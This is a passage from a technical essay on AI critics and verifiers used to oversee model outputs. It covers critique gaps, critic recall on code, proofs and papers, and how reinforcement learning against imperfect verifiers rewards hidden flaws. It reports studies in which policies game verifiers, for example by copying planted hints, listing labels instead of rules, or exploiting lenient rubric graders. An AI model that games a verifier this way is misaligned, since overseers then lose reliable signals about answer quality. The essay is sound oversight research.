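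The critic may have to try more than one value of $a$. With $a = 3$, the remainder is 1, as it would be for a prime, so this choice does not show that the number is composite. A few composite numbers, such as 561, pass the test for every $a$ that shares no factor with them. Gary Miller and Michael Rabin refined the test so that at least three-quarters of the possible choices of $a$ expose any odd composite number, including these. A critic that picks a few values at random will therefore almost certainly find one that works.

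For 91, finding the factors is just as easy. But for a 600-digit number, Fermat's test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. If the number is the product of two large random primes, no known method for ordinary computers can factor it in a reasonable time. A bounded critic can refute nearly every false claim that such a number is prime if the judge accepts a value of $a$ as a critique. If the judge accepts only a factor, the critic can refute hardly any of these claims, even though it detects that they are false every time.

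In the notation used earlier, the two judges apply different relations $V$ to the same answers. Bellare and Goldwasser stress that every NP problem has one decision problem but many search problems, one for each type of certificate that defines it. The gap between detecting a flaw and showing it therefore depends partly on the judge. A judge who doesn't know Fermat's theorem may demand factors, and teaching that judge the theorem could improve oversight more than training a better critic. But a developer who wants to repair the answer may still need the factors, which the test doesn't provide.

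### Measuring the gap in 2022

Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how much their models could detect but not put into a critique. They trained each model to answer questions, to say whether an answer was flawed and to write critiques, all at once, so that nothing the discriminator learned would be missing from the critic. A discriminator's output is a score and a critic's is text, so the experiment needed a common scale. Saunders and colleagues had the model write two answers to the same question and compared three quantities:

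- $G$ (generator) is the average quality of a single answer.
- $D$ (discriminator) is the average quality of whichever answer the discriminator scores higher.
- $C$ (critique) is the average quality when the choice depends on critiques. The model criticises both answers, a person rates how severe each valid critique is, and the answer with the less severe critique wins.

The discriminator–critique gap is $D - C$. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of problems and gives two independent answers to each. Both answers would be wrong 16 per cent of the time, so a perfect choice between them would be right 84 per cent of the time. If the discriminator's choices were right 78 per cent of the time ($D$) and the critic's 70 per cent ($C$), the gap would be 8 percentage points.

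The gap was positive for satisfiability and for summaries of a passage on a given topic. It was negative for adding six-digit numbers, alphabetizing words and answering multiple-choice reading questions, so on those tasks the critiques led to better choices than the discriminator's scores did. The gap on the summaries stayed about the same across five model sizes. It may have shrunk on most of the artificial tasks as the models got larger, but it grew on the reading questions. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task and that it was unclear whether training could close it in general.

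The negative gaps arose because, on the artificial tasks, a program that knew the truth replaced the human judge and threw out every invalid critique. A critic could therefore guess at a flaw with little confidence and be wrong without penalty, while the discriminator had no such check on its scores. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the gaps would become positive if the model had to rate its own critiques, but they did not test this. Real oversight also includes a judge who checks critiques, so the critic's advantage is not merely an artefact of the experiment.

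Complexity theory doesn't explain the positive gap for satisfiability, since a critic can scan the clauses once and find one that the policy's setting fails to satisfy. The gap must therefore come from how the models were built and trained. A critic with a reliable discriminator could even find such a clause by submitting each clause as its own formula and asking whether the setting fails to satisfy it. One likely contributor is that these models had learned to write the critique immediately, without first working through the clauses.

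For the summaries, some of the discriminator's advantage may have had nothing to do with flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could have recognised a particular contractor's writing style and learned that this person's answers tended to be worse. A verdict reached this way may often be right, but it gives a judge nothing to confirm. A larger gap would then not mean that the critic was leaving out anything useful.

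When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, their choices improved but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator's. In another test, the model had to tell an honest summary from one that a contractor had deliberately made misleading. Saunders and colleagues generated many critiques and used the score of the critique that the model itself rated most helpful. The accuracy of this method rose with the number of critiques but levelled off below the discriminator's.

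They also describe a case where the critic should do better. Suppose no human knows about a common security vulnerability. People would label code containing it as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels would learn to do the same. A critic might still point out the vulnerability, because people could recognise it once they saw it. Measurements on tasks with known answers cannot capture this advantage, because the discriminator in those tasks learns from correct labels.

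### Critics that succeed where discriminators fail

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI code-review model that often found bugs paid reviewers had missed. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The researchers trained discriminators to predict whether code had an inserted bug, using a large amount of extra data to make them as good as possible. In the 10 per cent of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 per cent of the time.

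These bugs were not easy for critics. The contractors who wrote them had access to a critic model and were told to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not enforce this strictly. But the 10 per cent were selected as the discriminator's worst cases, so almost any other method would compare well on them. Judging which was better overall would also require the discriminator's results on the bugs that the critics missed.

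McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to find out what a model knows, and they did not pursue the gap further. $D$ was meant to measure what the model could detect, but if they are right, the earlier measurements show only what one form of training brought out. A small or negative gap could then mean either that the critic is good or that the discriminator is poor.

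### Reasoning models

Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a verdict may follow a written search for errors, which blurs the distinction between discriminator and critic. Saunders and colleagues anticipated that writing critiques might help a model discriminate.

In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested detection and explanation together on models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini. Each model received a question with a long worked solution and had to label the solution correct or flawed and identify any error. Another language model then compared the error it named with the one an expert had described. The table gives the best score any model achieved on each task.

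| Material | Correct or flawed? (F1 score) | Flawed solutions in which the model named the right error |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.94 | 80% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | 69% |
| Questions that apply theorems | 0.87 | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on a program but the wrong reasons | not reported | 40% |

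Subtracting one column from the other would not give the gap. The F1 score combines the share of solutions labeled correct that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the model labels correct. Half of the solutions in the science set are correct, so a model that labeled every solution correct would score 0.67 without detecting any flaws.

On the science questions, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 were about equally good at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but GPT-4o was clearly worse at identifying the error. Recchia and colleagues infer that recognising a flawed solution and identifying what is wrong with it are distinct abilities. GPT-4o was the only one of the three not built as a reasoning model. This fits the idea that writing out its reasoning helps a critic locate errors, but three models are too few to establish it.

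Some of the apparent failures may be disagreements about what counts as the error. When Recchia and colleagues gave o3 both the correct and the flawed solutions to science questions, it agreed with the experts about the first error only 79 per cent of the time. The best score without the correct solution was 69 per cent, so better critics may be able to remove closer to 10 points of the shortfall than the full 31. For the theorem questions, the corresponding scores were 91 per cent with the correct solution and 87 per cent without it. For arguments about programs, human experts matched the reference description of the error only 60 per cent of the time, less often than the best model.

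A model can also detect a flaw without locating it, by solving the problem itself and noticing that its answer differs. Like Fermat's test, this shows that something is wrong but not where. The lowest score in the table is consistent with this. It came from arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, where comparing verdicts would not reveal the flaw. The best model identified the problem in only 40 per cent of these cases, and human experts did so in 26 per cent. Recchia and colleagues examined typical failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in such arguments.

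A different final answer can serve as a critique if the judge can check it. In the addition task, the judge can redo the sum. For a hard question in medicine or physics, the judge may have no easy way to tell which of two answers is right, in which case the critic has to find the faulty step.

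## How many real flaws do trained critics miss?

Complexity theory gives good reason to believe that every bounded critic misses some flaws, but only experiments can show how many. The results depend heavily on what the critic reviews. In one 2026 test, 11 of 12 language models caught more than 96 per cent of the bugs in short hardware designs. In another, the best of ten models found only about a fifth of the bugs that developers later fixed in whole software projects.

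A recall figure means little without a false-alarm rate, because a critic that objects to everything will flag every flawed answer. Even false alarms that mislead nobody take time to check. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently ended its rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5 per cent.

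### Early experiments with planted flaws

The easiest way to measure recall is to plant the flaws, since the researchers then know what the critic should find. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for the intended flaws in deliberately misleading summaries, with or without their model's critiques. People with critiques found these flaws about 50 per cent more often. We can't work out from this relative improvement what share of the planted flaws people still missed. We also can't work out the critic's own recall, because a person may notice a flaw that the critic missed or disregard a critique that was right.

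Two years later, McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on short programs with the inserted bugs described earlier, and on others with ChatGPT's own bugs, which a paid reviewer had already caught. CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also reported far more bugs that did not exist. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

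The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include both the real bug and an invented one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest score. The score combined a model's estimate of the critique's quality with a bonus for each passage the critique criticised. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques were longer, caught more bugs and invented more. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training a policy. CriticGPT's recall therefore depends partly on how many false alarms a developer accepts. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer.

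### Mathematical proofs

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and mathematicians graded every step in 200 of these. The first grading took 90 minutes per solution on average, and three rounds of review followed. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right and properly justified. By this standard, 158 solutions were flawed and 42 were correct.

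Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as critics. In one prompt, they asked for a verdict on every step, and they counted a solution as flagged if the critic rejected any step. In a separate prompt, they asked only for the first wrong step. The table gives results for seven of the critics.

| Critic | Flawed solutions flagged | Flawed solutions in which it named the first wrong step | Correct solutions flagged |
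|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 63% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 53% | 19% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 49% | 12% |
| o3 | 76% | 47% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59% | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 1% | 2% |

The last column covers only 42 correct solutions, so one false alarm adds more than two percentage points and small differences mean little.

GPT-5 did slightly better at locating the error when it had to judge every step. Pandit and colleagues' averages imply that the first step it rejected was the first wrong step in about 68 per cent of the flawed solutions. In roughly another quarter, it first rejected a different step. Some of those objections may still have been valid, because a solution can contain several errors. But the benchmark checks only the step number, so GPT-5 may have chosen the right step for the wrong reason. If we count only critiques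 that a judge could confirm, GPT-5's recall is therefore probably between 68 and 94 per cent.

The weaker critics missed flaws because they accepted nearly every step. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, for example, approved a proof that left out a required case. It also accepted a general claim that the solution had proved only for a single input. The problem was less apparent on an older benchmark with mostly easier questions, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines finding the first error with recognising correct solutions. On the new problems, it scored 2.5 on the same measure.

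In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks proposed solutions written in ordinary mathematical language, and it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5 per cent) were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős intended, while the other 50 relied on a different reading that often made the problem trivial.

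These figures show how many of the accepted answers were flawed, not what share of the flawed answers the verifier caught (its recall). Calculating recall also requires knowing how many flawed answers the verifier rejected, and the mathematicians did not grade the rejected answers. Suppose that Aletheia's verifier judged one answer to each problem, and that all 488 answers it rejected were flawed. It would then have caught 488 of 625 flawed answers, or 78 per cent. Recall would be lower if some rejected answers were correct, and higher if the verifier rejected several flawed drafts for each problem.

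The verifier also had little chance of catching some of the misreadings. Aletheia had not received the database's conventions for technical terms, so it often confused different valid meanings of the same term. The resulting answer can be a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a critic that checks each step will find no error.

### Code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as critics of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of short modules, each with a correct and a buggy version of the same design, as confirmed by simulation. Most of the bugs were genuine mistakes by code-writing models. The critic received the specification and one module from a pair, and had to judge whether the module was correct without running it.

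Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5 per cent of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2 to 59 per cent. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5 per cent of the bugs and rejected only 1.8 per cent of the correct modules. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs but rejected 13 per cent of the correct modules. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8 per cent of the bugs but rejected 59 per cent of the correct modules, so its objections were a poor guide to which modules had bugs. Llama 3.3 70B missed 26 per cent of the bugs and rejected 41 per cent of the correct modules.

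High recall does not always require this many false alarms. GPT-4.1 originally had to give its verdict before its reasons. When Mahmud told it to trace the circuit's logic step by step before deciding, its overall accuracy rose from 70 to 86 per cent, mostly because it rejected fewer correct modules.

Recall is far lower when critics have to search a whole project. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source projects, averaging 57,000 lines of code each, as they stood on 1 January 2025. They identified 2,457 bugs in these copies that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Ten models searched the copies for bugs, working as coding agents that could explore the files and run programs but had no access to the later fixes.

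Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna found less than 1 per cent of the maintainers' bugs when they had to review each project in a single session. Dividing the files among 740 sessions raised recall roughly tenfold. Even then, the highest recall was 20.8 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort, compared with 11.4 per cent at low effort. The extra effort raised the number of bugs Sol reported from 3,903 to 8,285 and the cost from $276 to $1,185. Models that reported more bugs generally found more of the maintainers' bugs.

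For every model, less than 9 per cent of the reported bugs matched one on the maintainers' list, but most of the unmatched reports also seem to have been real bugs. A panel of language models, instructed to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 84 per cent of a sample of them. Agreement between models is weak evidence by itself. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents unanimously endorsed a nonexistent security flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, which a single practical test then disproved. Paina and colleagues therefore also graded 180 reports by hand, without seeing the panel's verdicts. Among the 131 on which both reached a conclusion, they agreed with the panel 93 per cent of the time. The panel confirmed 64 to 73 per cent of the reports from the three least reliable models, and 89 to 95 per cent of those from the others.

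The agents mostly found different bugs from the ones that maintainers fixed. They were more likely to report wrong arithmetic or comparisons, which are visible in a few lines of code. Failures to handle a type of input that the program was supposed to support made up 18 per cent of the maintainers' bugs but only 8 per cent of the agents' reports. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular computing environment or when somebody looks at the program's visual output.

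Part of the measured shortfall comes from mistakes in the reference list. Paina and colleagues checked 100 of its bugs by hand and rejected 12. If the same share of the whole list is wrong, a perfect critic would score only 88 per cent, and the best measured result would correspond to an actual recall of about 24 per cent.

The two benchmarks also set different tasks. Mahmud's critics had to give one verdict on a short module with a specification, while Paina and colleagues' agents had to find specific bugs anywhere in a large project without being told what each part should do. Oversight of long answers is closer to the second task. Real code review also continues over several rounds as programmers revise their work. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested critics on 2,269 reviews of this kind and reports high rates of both missed defects and false alarms.

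### Scientific papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a set of 83 papers from ten fields that contain 91 known errors. The papers date from 2024 or later, and their authors had acknowledged every error. Fifty-nine of the errors led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The critics received the text and figures of each paper and had to list every error and its location. A report counted as a match only if it gave the right location and another language model judged that it described the same error.

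OpenAI's o3 did best, finding an average of 21.1 per cent of the known errors over eight runs. Only 6.1 per cent of its reports matched a known error, or about 15 unmatched reports for every match. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 10.1 per cent of the errors, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 6 per cent. These models date from early 2025, so current models may do much better.

Some of the unmatched reports may be real errors. Son and colleagues treated their list of errors as complete because expert case studies suggested that critics were very unlikely to have found genuine errors outside it. But the bug reports in PROBE show that many real flaws can be missing from a reference list, so the reported false-alarm rate for SPOT may be too high.

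The results also varied by type of error. In four attempts at each paper, o3 found about 63 per cent of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 found 44 per cent of the duplicated images in the same number of attempts, although its overall recall was much lower than o3's. A critic's overall recall may therefore not show that it misses an entire category of flaws.

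### Why published recall may be too high

A benchmark can only include flaws that somebody has found. Suppose a collection of programs contains 100 bugs, and people have found 50 of them. A critic finds 40 of these 50 and 5 of the others. Its measured recall is 80 per cent, but it has found only 45 per cent of all the bugs. This would happen if the bugs that people overlook were also hard for critics to find.

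People do overlook serious flaws. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Whenever it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, they judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent. The two groups were not equivalent, because the first contained only answers to which CriticGPT had objected. Still, a benchmark that relied on the original ratings would have counted these valid critiques as false alarms and would not have penalised CriticGPT for missing similar flaws.

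When the list of known flaws is incomplete, measured recall can be too high or too low. The agents in PROBE found 20.8 per cent of the bugs that the maintainers chose to fix. They also found thousands of apparently genuine bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, so their recall for all bugs could be higher or lower than that.

Planted flaws can also be easier to catch than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The planted bugs were small automatic changes, such as swapping one operator for another, while the natural bugs came from models that had tried to write a correct module. The 12 critics together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6 per cent) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8 per cent), so a benchmark with only planted bugs would have understated the miss rate by about two-thirds. Mahmud suggests that an automatic change leaves one visibly odd symbol, whereas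 a model's own bug sits in code that looks plausible throughout.

Inserted bugs can also be harder for people to find than natural ones. The contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT chose ones that a critic sometimes missed, and people found these less easily than ChatGPT's own bugs. But a reviewer had already caught every natural bug in that comparison, so the comparison excludes the natural bugs that are hardest for people to find.

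Errors in a benchmark's labels can make measured recall too low. Mahmud found six hardware modules labeled buggy that were equivalent to the correct versions and had failed their tests only because of simulator quirks. Before he removed them, they accounted for half of the bugs that the critics appeared to miss.

Finally, a critic can be right that an answer is flawed but point to the wrong flaw. If a critic flags 60 per cent of all modules at random, it will flag about 60 per cent of the buggy ones without finding any bugs. A judge who checks the critiques would reject all its critiques of those modules, so recall counted by valid critiques would be close to zero.

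To see how often this happened, Mahmud examined all 1,309 cases in which a critic had correctly called a module buggy. Two language models compared the critic's explanation with the correct module and the results of the failed simulation, and a third settled disagreements. A person checked every explanation that the models classified as false. The critic had identified the real defect in 94 per cent of the cases. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 per cent of the buggy modules and correctly explained the bug in only 41 per cent, which is the relevant figure for critique-based oversight.

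### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many flaws two critics have both missed.

Suppose that one critic finds 40 real flaws and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second critic found 20 of the first critic's 40 flaws, or half. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 30 flaws are also half of the total, so there are 60. In general, if the critics find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

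$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

Together, the critics have found $40 + 30 - 20 = 50$ different flaws, so an estimated 10 remain. The first critic's estimated recall is 40 out of 60, or 67 per cent, and the second's is 50 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the two critics find flaws independently. Suppose instead that there are another 40 flaws of a kind that neither critic ever notices. The critics' lists would be exactly the same, with 40 and 30 flaws and 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 60. But the true total would be 100, so the first critic's recall would be only 40 per cent, and 50 flaws would remain instead of 10.

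The estimate is also too low if the same flaws are merely harder for both critics. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probabilities that the first and second critics find flaw $i$, and let $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ be their averages over all $N$ flaws. For large numbers of flaws, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat N \approx N \, \frac{\bar p\, \bar q}{\bar p\, \bar q + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)}.$$

If flaws that are easy for one critic tend to be easy for the other, the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(p,q)$ is positive and the estimate is smaller than $N$. Suppose 40 flaws are easy and 60 are hard, and each critic finds an easy flaw with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. On average, each critic finds 42 flaws, and both critics find 33 of them. The estimate is $42 \times 42 / 33$, or about 53, when there are 100 flaws.

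The results from PROBE show how large this error can be. GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort reported an average of 2,774 bugs per run, and another run repeated about 57 per cent of them. Capture–recapture would put the total at $2{,}774 / 0.57$, or about 4,900, and Luna's recall at 57 per cent. But Luna found only 7.6 per cent of the bugs the maintainers fixed. If we treat the maintainers as the second critic, the estimated total is $2{,}774 / 0.076$, or more than 36,000. Both totals include some false reports, but these can't explain the sevenfold difference.

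The larger estimate may be too high because maintainers and agents tend to find different types of bugs, which can make the covariance negative and the overlap smaller than it would be by chance. The true total could lie anywhere between the two estimates, or there may be no fixed total to estimate. Paina and colleagues found that the agents' reports fit a statistical model with a stable core of bugs that most runs find and an unlimited supply of rare ones.

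Using a different model as the second critic would help only partly, because models from different developers often find the same bugs. When all nine Luna runs in a set had found one of the maintainers' bugs, another model found it 87 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when none of the nine had found it. Two critics this similar will nearly always give too low an estimate, which is best treated as a minimum. A second critic that works differently, such as a person who uses the software, is more likely to find the flaws that both models miss.

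## What does it mean when the critic finds nothing?

If an all-powerful prover finds nothing wrong with an answer, the answer has no checkable flaw. A bounded critic may have missed a flaw, so its finding nothing is evidence, but not proof, that the answer is sound. The strength of that evidence depends on the critic's recall and on how often the policy's answers are flawed. Both change once developers train the policy to produce answers in which the critic finds no flaws.

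### The probability of a flaw after silence

Let $\pi$ be the share of the policy's answers that have a checkable flaw. Let $r$ be the probability that the critic objects to a flawed answer, and $f$ the probability that it objects to a sound one. A share $\pi(1-r)$ of all answers are flawed and draw no objection, and a share $(1-\pi)(1-f)$ are sound and draw no objection. The probability that an answer is flawed if the critic is silent is therefore

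$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.2$, $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, the probability of a flaw falls from 20 per cent to $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72)$, or about 5 per cent, when the critic finds nothing. With an all-powerful prover, for which $r = 1$, it would fall to zero. If a correct judge rejects the bounded critic's false alarms, $f$ becomes 0 and the probability after the critic finds nothing is still about 5 per cent.

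The critic's silence multiplies the odds of a flaw by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, which is $2/9$ in this example. A second silent attempt would multiply them by $2/9$ again and bring the probability of a flaw down to about 1 per cent, but only if the critic's misses and false alarms were independent between attempts.

### The same critic on harder questions

Suppose a critic catches every flaw of some kinds (findable flaws), misses every flaw of other kinds (hidden flaws) and never raises a false alarm. A hidden flaw is still checkable, because the judge would recognise it if somebody pointed it out. The table shows what happens when the policy gives 100 answers to easier questions and 100 to harder ones.

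| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 70 | 5 |
| Answers with findable flaws | 24 | 89 |
| Answers with hidden flaws | 6 | 6 |
| Critic's recall | 80% | 94% |
| Answers accepted | 76 | 11 |
| Share of accepted answers that are flawed | 8% | 55% |

The critic's recall is higher on the harder questions, but finding nothing there is much weaker evidence that an answer is sound. The critic misses the same number of flaws in both columns, while the harder questions have fewer than half as many sound answers. A developer who knows only the recall can't tell these situations apart.

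Few attempts at open problems are correct, so even a verifier that misses only a small share of flawed answers can accept more flawed answers than sound ones. This may partly explain why more than two-thirds of the gradable answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted on open Erdős problems were fundamentally flawed.

A developer could at least tell from the low acceptance rate on the harder questions that something was wrong. Training the policy against the critic removes this signal, because the training is meant to raise the acceptance rate.

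### What training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that received high rewards. If the policy is rewarded when the critic finds no flaw, a sound answer and an answer with a flaw the critic misses receive the same reward.

Suppose that training on the easier questions eliminates every flaw the critic can find and leaves the ratio of sound answers to answers with flaws it misses unchanged. The share of sound answers rises from 70 per cent to about 92 per cent. But the critic's recall falls from 80 per cent to zero, even though the critic hasn't changed, because it misses all the flaws that remain. About 8 per cent of all answers are now flawed, and so are about 8 per cent of those the critic accepts, so its finding nothing is no longer evidence that an answer is sound. A developer who combined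 the new flaw rate with the old recall would wrongly conclude that less than 2 per cent of accepted answers were flawed.

Training can also change the ratio. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some incorrect ones, much like a critic whose false alarms a correct judge throws out. Let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are flawed. Divide the answers into sound ones ($G$), ones with hidden flaws ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and for each group let $\bar s$ be the gradient of its log-probability, which gives the direction of parameter change that raises that probability fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, $q$ grows if and only if

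$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour sound answers over rejected ones also favour answers with hidden flaws over sound ones. For example, a policy might learn to write proofs in a complete and confident style, which makes errors harder to notice. The second term is never negative, and for given gradients it grows with $q$. When a larger share of the accepted answers have hidden flaws, more of the reward goes to those answers and training reinforces them more strongly.

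The simplest policy has one adjustable score for each of the three groups and chooses a group with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The first term is then $-1$ and the second is $2q$, so $q$ grows only if more than half of the accepted answers are flawed. Training would therefore reduce the share of hidden flaws on the easier questions, where it starts at 8 per cent, and increase it on the harder ones, where it starts at 55 per cent. A real network uses the same parameters for all kinds of answers, so it has no such simple threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness rose when $q$ started at 0.1 and fell when it started at 0.5. When $q$ started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell.

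They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had the right last two digits but was wrong earlier, so the model could pass by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples of which 30 per cent were correct, 30 per cent had errors that the verifier missed and 40 per cent had errors that it caught. The verifier's recall on this mix was 57 per cent. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct, so its recall had fallen below 1 per cent.

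Moya and colleagues designed this task to make cheating easy, so the result shows how large the effect can be rather than its usual size. Models can also cheat without a planted hint. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines tasks in which a model has to infer a general rule from labeled examples. Models trained against a verifier that checked only the labels often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example.

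### A critic that lags behind the policy

Saunders and colleagues described this danger in 2022, in an appendix section they labeled "highly speculative". They consider a task that people can judge correctly only with critiques. Suppose the policy can write some good answers, but the critic can't always explain why a worse answer is worse. Training then has no signal to discourage the worse answer, so the policy may never learn to prefer the good ones. If developers keep optimising for answers that draw no valid critique, they get answers that look good to people but aren't. To avoid this, Saunders and colleagues recommend training the critic until its ability at least matches the policy's, or $C \geq G$ in their notation.

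But $C \geq G$, as Saunders and colleagues measure it, requires only that choosing between two answers with the help of critiques works at least as well as taking one at random. The critic in the table meets this requirement easily, since it would raise the share of sound answers from 70 to 87 per cent on the easier questions and from 5 to about 9 per cent on the harder ones. It still misses every hidden flaw, and more than half of the answers it accepts on the harder questions are flawed. Saunders and colleagues also describe a more ambitious goal, $C = D$, which requires the model to be able to explain to people what is wrong with every answer it recognises as poor.

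Saunders and colleagues tested the critiques as a training signal without training a policy on them. Their best-of-$N$ test works like their measurement of $C$, except that the critiques are used to choose among $N$ answers instead of two. A larger $N$ puts more pressure on the critic because a flawed answer has more chances to get past it. Choosing from four answers gave consistently better results than choosing from two, but choosing from eight was possibly worse than from four. The results were noisy, and larger models did not gain more than smaller ones. They concluded that their critics were not robust judges of quality.

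Missed flaws alone would not make best-of-eight worse than best-of-four. For the critic described in the table, the share of sound answers to the easier questions would level off at 92 per cent as $N$ increased. A real decline would occur only if the critic rated some flawed answers above sound ones, for example because a vague summary contains fewer specific statements to criticise.

More encouragingly, they also found that as models got larger, their ability to critique their own answers improved faster than those answers became harder to critique. But these models had learned only by imitating human examples, and Saunders and colleagues did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

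### Tracking real quality during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions and independently checked the quality of its answers. A language model acting as verifier decided which items on a list of criteria each answer met, so it missed a flaw whenever it credited a criterion the answer didn't meet. The verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others.

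Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the verifier had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

| Verifier used in training | Wrong credits among new ones, medicine | Wrong credits among new ones, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

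With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained on medical questions improved until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the policy improved until the end of training. A better critic therefore misses fewer flaws at the start and can also keep its misses from becoming more common during training. The panel's verdicts aren't ground truth, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

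The types of error hardly changed during training. The verifiers credited answers that met only one of two required conditions, treated implied statements as explicit, or accepted a related claim in place of the required one. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. So in this experiment, a sample of the verifier's misses from before training would have shown which kinds of flaws to expect, but not how common they would become.

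Even the strong verifier couldn't penalise problems that the criteria didn't cover. After a policy was trained against it on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 86 per cent of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78 per cent when it judged overall quality. About 90 per cent of the weight in the criteria rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

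### Retraining the critic in DeepSeekMath-V2

If the policy learns to exploit certain errors that the critic misses, the developer can train the critic on them to restore its recall, then resume training the policy. Shao, Luo and colleagues did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) with a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Li and colleagues describe the method as debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique.

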